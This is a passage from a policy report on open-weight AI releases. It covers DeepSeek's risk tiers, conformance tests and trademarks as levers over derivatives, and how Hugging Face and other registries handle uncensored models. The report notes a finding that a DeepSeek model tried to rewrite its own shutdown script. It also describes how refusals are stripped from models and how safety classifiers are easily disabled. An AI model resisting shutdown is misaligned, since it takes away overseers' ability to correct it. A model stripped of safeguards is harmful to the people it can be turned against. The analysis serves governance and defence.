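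Staging works only if defenders use the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models get some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but that warning is getting shorter. If a rival publishes a similar model during a long staged release, the developer will have delayed legitimate users without delaying anyone else.

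#### DeepSeek's tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for when it would not release a model's weights. The rules cover four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers in each area (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*; 刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

| Tier | How the model compares in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
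|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to set "red lines", strict safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee must approve |

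A model can't offset a high risk in one area with low risks in the others. DeepSeek also decides separately whether to publish the weights and whether to offer the model through its own service, and it tests models it plans to publish with the service's filters off. This matters because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

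However, switching off the filters is a milder test than OpenAI's because it shows how the published weights behave unmodified, but not what they could do after someone trains them for harm.

The rules also have no fixed limit for L1. As the strongest open model improves, a model that would have needed special approval last year can be released after the usual assessment. This is the same problem of small steps, though DeepSeek does record a model's cumulative contribution to risk. The L3 rule is stricter, but outsiders can't check it, because DeepSeek draws the committee from its own staff, adds outside experts only when it sees a need, and keeps the record of the safety margin internal.

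One of the listed safeguards, DeepSeek's licences and use terms, seems to offer little protection. 程 reports that they are supposed to cover all the harms DeepSeek has identified, but DeepSeek mostly publishes weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use.

It's also unclear how committed DeepSeek is to the rules. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, one day after publication. DeepSeek may be revising it, or may have decided against publishing such rules.

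### The case for releasing anyway

Open weights also have safety benefits. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, in more depth than a company's service would have allowed. Much of what researchers know about how fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from experiments on open models. Thinking Machines adds that if only a few companies know how to train and run strong models, everyone else will be less able to understand or govern them. Hospitals and governments can also run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a foreign company.

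Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't automatically safe either. A safeguard that blocks every question about hacking can hinder people defending a network, and they can't remove it from a closed model.

Gomes makes the stronger claim that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere and makes it harder to see. People who can't get a model openly may use leaked copies, unauthorised services or providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 host regions with GPUs, so for many governments an open model is the only strong model they can run themselves.

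The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but the smugglers could obtain chips that already existed, and the employees could open public websites. People can't download weights that a developer has never published unless someone steals them.

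How much risk moves elsewhere depends on what people would use instead:

risk avoided by withholding = risk if the model is public − risk if people turn to the next best model

If a stronger open model already exists, the two terms on the right are nearly equal, so withholding the new model achieves very little and Gomes's argument is convincing. If the new model would be by far the most capable open one, people who want to misuse it must use a weaker model or a closed service that may detect them. Withholding it then avoids real risk, at least until a rival catches up. DeepSeek's tiers roughly follow this logic, since they are most permissive where an open alternative is already better.

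The benefit of holding back a model also depends on what other developers do. A company that holds back alone may gain only a few months before another releases a similar model, but if several leading companies held back together, the best alternative would be much weaker. Each of them would be tempted to release first, because the first to release will attract the people who build derivatives.

Those people matter for safety too. If a careful developer withholds its weights, they will fine-tune a rival's model instead, and the rival may have done less testing and left its training data unfiltered.

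## Reference implementations, conformance tests and names

A developer that publishes its weights can still withhold other things, such as its name or a service that users want, and offer them only to people whose derivatives meet its standards. Several software projects decide this way which versions count as genuine, while leaving their code free. They usually have a reference implementation, the official working version that people judge others against. Many also have a conformance test, a set of checks that a version must pass before its maker may call it compatible.

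Open-source licences allow this because they cover the code but not the name. Mitchell points out in *Trademark Undefined Behavior* that no common open licence gives up trademark rights, and that companies such as Red Hat rely heavily on them. Anyone may sell a modified copy of Red Hat's code, but not as a Red Hat product.

### Android

Google publishes the source code of each new version of Android, and anyone can modify it and sell devices that run it. But the code covers only the basic features of an operating system. The Play Store, Google Search and many of the programming interfaces that apps rely on belong to Google, and manufacturers need a contract with Google to include them.

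To get one, the manufacturer must first make its device compatible. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* describes two requirements. The device must comply with a definition document, which Google writes after consulting manufacturers, and it must pass a test suite, which manufacturers can download for free and run themselves. The requirements are meant to ensure that any app written with Android's standard tools will work on any compatible device. According to the project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, nobody has to take part, but only compatible devices can carry the Android name or qualify for Google Play. Passing doesn't guarantee access to Google Play, since Google typically does its own check of a device before licensing the store.

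Manufacturers care about the test because the reward is valuable. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) found that the Play Store accounted for over 90% of app downloads on Android devices. Manufacturers called it a "must-have", partly because users could not lawfully install it themselves. Google's programming interfaces also pulled further ahead of the free ones over the years, so more and more apps would have malfunctioned on a device without Google's.

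From 2011 at the latest, Google also required manufacturers that wanted the Play Store to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement. Under the agreement, every Android-based device they sold had to be compatible, including devices with none of Google's apps.

Amazon tried to license Fire OS, its fork of Android, to other manufacturers in 2012 and 2013, according to Business Insider's *Google made it impossible for Amazon to license its own version* (2018). Six of the largest refused and told Amazon that accepting would clearly breach these agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS failed for other reasons, such as its lack of the Play Store, which was also Google's decision. Amazon could still put Fire OS on its own products, and Amazon (2026) lists it as one of two systems that run on Fire TV devices.

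The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018 for these agreements and related practices, such as requiring manufacturers to install Google Search. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected one part of the case and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

The ruling left most of Google's system intact. The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on devices that carried its apps, and objected only to the rule for devices without them. Google argued that incompatible versions would hurt its reputation. The General Court answered that Google could have restricted competition less by keeping the name "Android" off those devices, and had given no detailed evidence that this wouldn't work. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court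 (Second Chamber)* (2026) did not reassess that point, because appeals cover only questions of law. On this reasoning, a dominant company may withhold its name and services from a fork, but may not use them to stop its partners from selling the fork.

### Java, Kubernetes and Firefox

The owner of a test can also use it against a competitor. Sun Microsystems controlled the Java programming language. In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation began writing its own version, Harmony, without Sun's code, but it still needed Sun's test kit. According to the foundation at the time, a version that passed the tests could call itself compatible and received rights to any patents that no version of Java could avoid using.

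Sun offered the kit only on terms that limited where people could use the software. For example, users could not have freely run Harmony on an ordinary computer inside a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. Magnusson (2007), in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, complained that these terms protected Sun's commercial business and broke the rules Sun had agreed to. After buying Sun, Oracle kept the restriction. Apache left Java's executive committee in protest in December 2010, as it explained in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee*. Apache retired Harmony eleven months later, though the dispute may not have been the only reason.

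Apache explained that even if Harmony had passed, anyone who modified it would have had to license the kit and test their own version before calling it compatible. A certificate of this kind covers only the version tested, so derivatives do not inherit it.

Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers, has a less contentious system. Kubernetes belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation. A company that sells a version of Kubernetes runs an open-source test on it and submits the results. If CNCF accepts them, the company may use a "Certified Kubernetes" logo and put "Kubernetes" in its product's name. The scheme began with 32 products, according to the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program*, and CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* now reports over 90.

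The terms cover changes made after certification. The company can't stop customers from running the same test themselves. If a modified product no longer seems to pass, the company has 30 days after a warning to pass again or remove the logo. Permission to use the logo also expires, usually about a year after the release of the certified Kubernetes version, unless the company keeps certifying newer versions. CNCF recommends programmes like this as an alternative to restricting what people may do with the code.

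Mozilla's only leverage over modified versions of Firefox was the name. Its trademark policy required anyone who redistributed a modified Firefox to get its approval, as LWN recounts. Debian had to modify the browser, for instance so that Debian's own package manager could update it. Mozilla could have given Debian special permission, but Debian's rules forbid licences that don't extend to its users. After Mozilla complained in February 2006, Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and shipped it under that name for ten years. It went back to "Firefox" in 2016, when Connor (2016), writing from Mozilla's side in *Bug#815006*, said he thought Mozilla's position now complied with Debian's rules. Losing the name did Debian little harm, because its users got their browser from Debian whatever it was called.

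### What open-weight developers have

These systems all combine a test, a reward for passing and an owner who can withhold the reward. The more a version loses without the reward, the more control the owner has. A phone without the Play Store was hard to sell, but a renamed browser worked as well as before.

Open-weight developers have some of these elements, but the measures in the table don't combine all of them with safety.

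| Measure | What it checks | What the user or maker gains | Does it cover safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prompt formats and code for running the model | Nothing | A model that works properly | No |
| Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompts and answers, if the operator runs the classifier | Fewer harmful answers | Yes |
| Moonshot's test of hosting companies | Whether a hosted Kimi model performs like Moonshot's own | A good result on a public leaderboard | No |
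| "Built with Llama" and similar naming rules | Nothing | Compliance with the licence | No |

A prompt format is the layout a chat model needs a conversation to be in, including markers for where each turn begins. Developers publish a template that produces this format, and mistakes in the template can make a model perform worse. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, tells people who want Kimi K2 to use software tools reliably to get a copy with Moonshot's corrected template. Makers of derivatives therefore have good reason to follow the official version. But Moonshot can't withhold the template from anyone, and an uncensored model benefits from it as much as any other.

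Meta's licence requires every derivative to use the Llama name, so users can learn a model's origin from its name but nothing about its behaviour. Meta could instead have reserved the name for derivatives that keep their refusals, as CNCF reserves "Kubernetes" for products that pass its conformance tests. Requiring the name on every derivative may also weaken the trademark, since Mitchell explains that trademark owners must keep some control over how others use their marks.

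### Moonshot's test of hosting companies

Moonshot has come closest to a real conformance test. Many companies sell access to its Kimi models on their own servers, and users kept reporting benchmark scores below the official ones. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong settings, but also reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts. Moonshot worried that users would blame the model for the hosts' mistakes.

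It therefore published the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then tests how well the hosted model reads text in images, answers questions about images, solves competition maths problems with very long answers, calls software tools, and writes programs. The maths problems are included partly to reveal quantisation damage that shorter tests miss. None of the checks concerns safety, so a host could remove every refusal from Kimi and still pass if the model's abilities were unaffected.

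The tool-calling check is the most useful model for a safety test because it compares the host's decisions with those of a reference, Moonshot's own service. EvalScope, which offers a version of the check, uses 2,000 requests and calculates the similarity as an F1 score:

similarity = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) ÷ (requests where the reference does + requests where the host does)

Suppose the reference calls a tool for 1,000 requests, the host for 900, and both do so for 800. The similarity is 1,600 ÷ 1,900, or 84%. A November 2025 results table in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* has a threshold of 73%. The threshold is probably well below 100% because models choose their words partly at random, so even two runs of the same model will differ.

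The same formula would work for refusals. If the official model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, an uncensored copy that refuses only 50 of those would score 10% and fail. But a copy that refuses only 700 because of accidental damage would score 85%, so a safety test would need a much higher threshold than 73%. If the test also included harmless requests, a model that refused too many of them would lose points. The main drawback is that the formula measures similarity to the original, so a derivative much safer than its parent would also score badly. A developer whose own model refuses little would therefore need a fixed standard instead.

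### Why an operator can leave out a safety classifier

Some developers release a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges content against a policy that the operator writes, so it doesn't necessarily enforce OpenAI's own safety norms.

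A typical application sends the user's prompt to the classifier, passes it to the main model only if the classifier approves, and checks the answer before showing it. These steps are instructions in the operator's program, so the operator can delete them. The main model then receives the prompt directly and answers it just as well, because its weights don't depend on the classifier. Casper and colleagues therefore call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

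Classifiers have an advantage over refusals for operators who want to be safe, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier. A company can put Llama Guard in front of a derivative that has accidentally lost some of its refusals, and it can use the same classifier for models from several families. But Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which recommends tools like Llama Guard, acknowledges that it's hard to ensure that people downstream follow the developer's guidance. Leaving out a safety classifier also makes an application slightly faster and cheaper to run, unlike leaving out the Play Store, which made a phone much less useful to its buyers.

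### A hosting company and an anonymous uploader

If Moonshot added a refusal test to its verifier, a company that hosts a fine-tuned Kimi model for business customers would probably take it. Many hosts sell nearly the same product, so customers might well look at a public leaderboard before choosing one. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can prepare for the launch, and its K3 licence exempts customers of certified partners from displaying Kimi's name. Moonshot could make both benefits depend on the test.

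A refusal test would take little computing time. Moonshot's existing checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours, and a refusal test needs much shorter answers than competition maths. If the fine-tuned model failed, the host could restore its refusals or add a classifier, since the test would cover the whole service and not only the weights.

Moonshot might go further and refuse to certify any host that also offers an uncensored Kimi, a condition similar to Google's anti-fragmentation agreements. The legal risk is probably lower for Moonshot, because the EU's objection to those agreements depended on Google's dominance and Moonshot has strong rivals. But a host that disliked the condition could drop its certificate and promote a rival's model. Phone manufacturers could hardly do the same to Google when nearly every Android app came through the Play Store.

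An anonymous uploader of an uncensored Kimi has no customers to lose and doesn't need early access, and the model works fully without any service from Moonshot. Moonshot would also find it hard to withhold the name, because trademark law generally lets people use a product's name to refer to it, and the uploader may be able to truthfully say that the model is a modified Kimi. The people who download the model want one that would fail the conformance test, so the lack of a certificate might help them find it.

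In theory, a developer could make its models depend on a service, as Google did by putting popular features in its own apps and interfaces. For instance, it might offer a very good search tool that works only with certified derivatives. However, other companies sell search tools too, and many people choose open weights to avoid relying on the developer. Amazon's Fire OS also survived without Google's services on devices that Amazon sold itself, which suggests that this approach has limits.

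### What a safety mark would need

CNCF's guidelines could accommodate a safety mark, because they allow a conformance programme to include security requirements as well as compatibility. But they also recommend objectively measurable criteria, which are harder to set for refusals than for software. A software test can check for a specified result, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and the AI judges in Han and Takahashi's study often disagreed. A mark would need a clear rule for borderline answers and probably some human checks.

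The test would also need enough prompts to distinguish real damage from chance. If a parent model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its derivative refuses 90%, 100 prompts are too few to detect the difference reliably, because differences of that size often arise by chance. With 400 prompts, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Kubernetes publishes its whole test so that customers can check the results. If all the prompts in a safety test were public, a maker could train a model to refuse exactly those prompts and little else. Keeping the prompts secret would prevent this but would force customers to trust whoever runs the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the prompts, keep the rest secret and replace them regularly.

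Retesting is simpler in one respect for models than for software, because a published set of weights doesn't change. A certificate could identify the exact file by its digital fingerprint, and any fine-tuned, merged or quantised copy would have a different fingerprint and need a new test. The maker of a third-generation model could therefore earn the mark even if nobody in the second generation had tried, but couldn't inherit it from an earlier model. The mark wouldn't show how the certified model behaves after someone fine-tunes it again.

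The Java dispute is a reason not to leave the test entirely to the original developer, which may compete with the makers of derivatives. A developer could use "safety" to exclude a rival host, just as Sun, according to Apache, used compatibility to protect its own business. CNCF asks for several companies and users to help design a test, partly to avoid this.

It's unclear whether any original developer has tried a safety mark for derivatives. The industry consortium MLCommons released something similar in December 2024, a benchmark called AILuminate that grades chat models from "Poor" to "Excellent" on their answers to hazardous prompts, some of which are secret. The benchmark is an independent test, but MLCommons has no app store or popular model name to withhold from a model with a poor grade, so the grade matters mainly to makers whose customers ask for one.

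## Who controls the places where derivatives are distributed

Google's control over phone makers came partly from owning the store where people get Android apps. Derivative models also reach most of their users through a few websites, and the company that runs such a site can refuse to host a model even if its licence lets anyone distribute it. But original developers seldom run these sites, so they usually have to persuade another company to refuse the model.

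### How a registry can override a project's maintainers

A registry is the site where most users of a given kind of software download it and its updates. Its operator ultimately decides which files people get when they request a project by name. Operators normally leave this decision to each project's maintainers, but a 2024 dispute over WordPress showed that operators can make it themselves.

WordPress is a program for building websites, and its users add features by installing plugins, mostly from WordPress.org. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, controls that site. He also runs Automattic, which competes with the hosting company WP Engine. In September 2024 he publicly accused WP Engine of misusing the WordPress name and contributing too little to the project, and he blocked the company from WordPress.org. The block prevented WP Engine from publishing updates there to Advanced Custom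 Fields, a plugin it maintained that was used on over two million websites.

On 12 October, WordPress.org replaced the plugin with its own fork, Secure Custom Fields. Mullenweg said this was to fix a security problem and remove promotions for paid features. Websites that updated the plugin from WordPress.org then got the fork, in some cases automatically. The plugin's licence allowed anyone to fork it, but this fork also took over the original's listing and many of its users. In December a federal court in California ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to return the listing, which they did within days.

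The operator of a model registry decides what people can find and download there, but it has less power over copies people already have, because a downloaded model doesn't normally update itself.

### Who runs the registries for models

Hugging Face is by far the largest platform for distributing derivative models. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library from which users can install a model with a single command. GitHub hosts many of the applications that people build on models.

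ModelScope, a Chinese site, is unusual because an original developer, Alibaba, owns it. Alibaba could remove uncensored versions of its Qwen models from the site without asking anyone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 1,670 uncensored models there, but doesn't report how many came from Qwen. Owning a site evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will enforce safety norms there.

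Hugging Face may soon belong to an original developer too. Nvidia, which publishes its own open-weight models, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), writes that over 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, and promises continued support for models "from every model builder". The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The deal has not closed, and on 4 December Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, EconoTimes, 2026).

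The purchase would probably not lead to stricter rules on derivatives. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI models run on, so it gains when people use more open models, whoever made them.

### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most detailed figures on who makes and distributes these models. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. It found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as compressed copies of uncensored models, 547 as merges, 178 as harmful datasets and the other 30% as false matches. No person checked these labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong.

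At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of those had published only one. Removing a model's refusals used to take some technical knowledge, but a free tool released in late 2025 automated the work. New originals rose from about 89 per month before the tool's release to about 338 per month afterward.

Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three redistributors made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher (36%), Triangle104 (11%) and RichardErkhov (4%). RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so a single team may have made about 40% of the copies 10a Labs counted. Triangle104's account has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

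10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. This category is rather broad, since it also covers content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. The study seems to have had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents. The 25% also doesn't measure how much people use the applications. They had about seven stars each on average, so most probably have few users.

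#### Why an earlier count was higher

Lin and colleagues had counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025, over three times as many as 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. They collected 17,104 language models by searching for related terms and well-known model names, then linked each one to its parent models and training data. They labelled some as censored or uncensored and trained a neural network to infer the other models' labels from these links. For instance, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on toxic data is probably uncensored too, even if its page doesn't mention it.

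Most of the difference disappears when the same kinds of model are compared.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Upload dates | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts as uncensored | Any language model without proper safeguards | A model whose safeguards someone removed on purpose |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018 |
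| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

The totals are close partly by coincidence, because the periods and definitions differ. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral with almost 20 million downloads. That model does not count as uncensored under 10a Labs' definition.

"Uncensored" models also refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them with 55 harmful prompts, and the models answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Compressed copies answered 68% of the prompts and the models they came from answered 72%, so a user gets much the same behaviour from a redistributor's compressed copy as from the original upload.

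Lin and colleagues found the tag "Not For All Audiences" on only 16.5% of the uncensored models, and they report these as models Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its content policy. But uploaders can add the tag themselves, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, so Hugging Face itself may have flagged far fewer. Tagged models also remain available to download. The 16.5% is therefore a poor measure of how strictly the site enforces its rules.

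### What deleting an upload achieves

10a Labs argues that deleting an original achieves little because originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. But one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by other accounts, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals had about two each. Some copies of the same original also come from a single redistributor, since mradermacher often publishes two compressed versions of a model.

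However, all 8,164 copies in the count were on Hugging Face. The company could delete them along with the original, and many pages for compressed models name the model they came from. Copies that remain on the site are there mostly because the company hasn't looked for them.

Copies on other sites are harder to deal with. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites and found that 33% of the uncensored models were on at least one of them. They did not test whether those copies would remain after the models were deleted from Hugging Face, but a recent malware case suggests that some would. In November 2026, a security researcher found five models on Hugging Face that contained a hidden program for taking over Windows computers. Hugging Face disabled all five, but one copy was still available on Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).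 The two sites are unlikely to disagree about removing malware, so the copy probably stayed up because they act separately.

People who have downloaded a model can upload it again after a site deletes it. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. 404 Media found that about 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest didn't turn up there, which suggests that deletion can have some effect, though they may have gone to other sites.

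Some people now archive models so that they stay available even if their hosts stop offering them. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central site. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person still has. On 30 November the archive had 33 entries, 23 of them uncensored. All 30 of the source pages it listed were still on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive had not been needed by then. But a developer who wanted a model removed from a larger archive of this kind would have no single company to ask.

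10a Labs cites the Triangle104 account as evidence that copies of models persist after the originals are removed. It says copies of the account's 936 models are still available, but gives no measurements. It's unclear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the originals. A comparison of how easily people could find these models before and after the removal would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

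### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face's content policy, last dated April 2025, doesn't specifically ban uncensored models. It forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The company can remove content or suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that the company also reserves the right to act against content outside the listed categories if AI developments create new risks.

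Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach of this policy, which seems too strong. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that someone can strip a model's safeguards without designing it for an attack. The same model might write malware for one person and violent fiction for another, so Hugging Face has to decide what the model was designed for. The easiest evidence is the uploader's description.

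Stokel-Walker's investigation, which Transformer published on 11 November 2026, suggests that Hugging Face enforces the policy inconsistently. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other uncensored version stayed up. Its name didn't mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

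Hugging Face removed only one of the models advertised for offensive hacking. It left up others from different accounts, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose maker claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. Removing every model marketed for attacks and leaving the rest would at least have been a clear rule, though makers could easily have evaded it by changing a model's name.

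Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy clearly forbids. These models are more likely to be there because Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints than because of the policy's ambiguous wording. Lin and colleagues criticise Hugging Face for relying on user reports, and its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which may discourage some people from reporting.

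Hugging Face could search for violations itself. The researcher who found the hidden malware had scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site. Finding a hidden program is much easier than judging how a model behaves, but a search of names and descriptions would have found the models that Stokel-Walker listed.

#### Restricting access without deleting

Hugging Face also lets uploaders gate a model, requiring people to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading it. A gate gives the uploader a record of who downloaded the model and may put off casual users. But it applies only to that page, so when Meta gated Llama 3, people who disliked the conditions could use an ungated copy.

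In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a derivative of GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. GPT-J is an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Researchers criticised the release, and Hugging Face, which hosted the derivative, first restricted access to it and then disabled downloads. Copies remained available elsewhere.

### Whether original developers have asked for removals

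No original developer is known to have asked a host to remove a derivative because it lacked safeguards. Hugging Face made the GPT-4chan decision after public criticism, not at EleutherAI's request. Meta's 2023 takedown notice to GitHub concerned access to the original Llama weights.

In January 2024, someone uploaded a leaked Mistral model to Hugging Face. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 and shared it privately with some customers. The company had a commercial interest in the case, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak without demanding the model's removal. He only left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

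There may have been private requests. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives, so a formal legal demand would be public, but an informal email between companies could easily stay unknown.

A developer that wanted a derivative removed from Hugging Face could report it like any other user or send a copyright notice. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the uploader can contest the notice, and the developer then has 14 business days to begin legal action before Hugging Face may restore the model. The developer would therefore have to be ready to argue in court that it owns a copyright in the weights and that removing refusals infringes it, and both claims are doubtful.

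Many developers have also released their models under licences that give them no grounds to complain about uncensored versions. In 10a Labs' data, Qwen accounts for roughly 30% of uncensored models, and most Qwen models have a permissive licence that allows the removal of safeguards. Meta's Llama accounts for roughly another 30% and Google's Gemma for roughly 10%. Only some versions of Meta's and Google's terms prohibit removing safeguards, so the two companies could cite such a term against at most 40% of uncensored models.

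A host can remove a model for breaking the site's own rules, even if it has none of these rights. So a developer would do better to argue that the model breaches the content policy than to rely on the licence.

### Whether to act against redistributors

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of uncensored models. A host that wanted to reduce this supply could focus on a few redistributors instead of more than a thousand producers. Redistributors' share of downloads has grown, so a change in what they offer would affect many users.

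Convenience seems to influence what people use. Among the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's library. The number of new applications also began to rise in mid-2025, when Ollama was becoming easier to use, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. This timing is only suggestive, because interest in running models at home was growing anyway. Still, Ollama might reduce casual use more by dropping that one family from its library than Hugging Face would by deleting hundreds of obscure models.

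The effect on determined users would be much smaller. Compressing a model takes few resources and is mostly automatic, so other people could replace a banned redistributor. Beyond this, mradermacher offers a well-organised service, with a public request system and about 3,000 discussions. Its users would lose some convenience for a while, but not the models. Producers would also keep working, and at the rate of early 2026 they could replace all 3,471 originals in about ten months.

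Banning whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. RichardErkhov has published over 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs identified only 364 as compressed copies of uncensored ones. That is 1.4%, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6%. It puts mradermacher's share at 80%, but that may be much too high if 10a Labs calculated it in the same way. Deleting individual models would spare most of the ordinary ones but would take the host more work.

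There are also legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. Hugging Face had one in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent attacked its systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company's security team first tried a leading American model but couldn't use it for the investigation, and turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. However, GLM 5.2 was not an uncensored derivative, so the case doesn't show that defenders need a model with no refusals.

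Experts disagree about whether the benefits of distributing uncensored models justify the risks. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals thinks most demand comes from legitimate research, though he has an interest in believing this. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but objects to offering them to everyone because many people who would download one could not make one themselves. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research made refusals easier to remove, favours a compromise in which people can customise a model without removing every safeguard.

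Hosts also have different views. GitHub explicitly allows "dual-use" security material, which is useful for both attack and defence, because it considers publication a net benefit to the security community. It restricts such material only in rare cases of widespread abuse.

Hugging Face could reasonably start by removing models whose makers advertise them for attacks. Its policy already covers these models, and defenders who need a less restrictive model would still have many to choose from. A ban on all uncensored models would inconvenience casual misusers more, but it would also push the most committed users towards private archives. Models exchanged privately would be much harder for researchers to study, since 10a Labs and Lin et al. both relied on Hugging Face's public pages for their counts.

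## What the law asks of original developers and of those who modify models

A host can refuse to remove an uncensored model, and the maker of a derivative may never have agreed to the developer's licence, but a law could bind them both. Lawmakers' two main options are to hold the original developer responsible for what others turn its model into and to place duties on the people who modify it. California's legislature passed a bill of the first kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union has rules of the second kind in force.

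### California's vetoed bill

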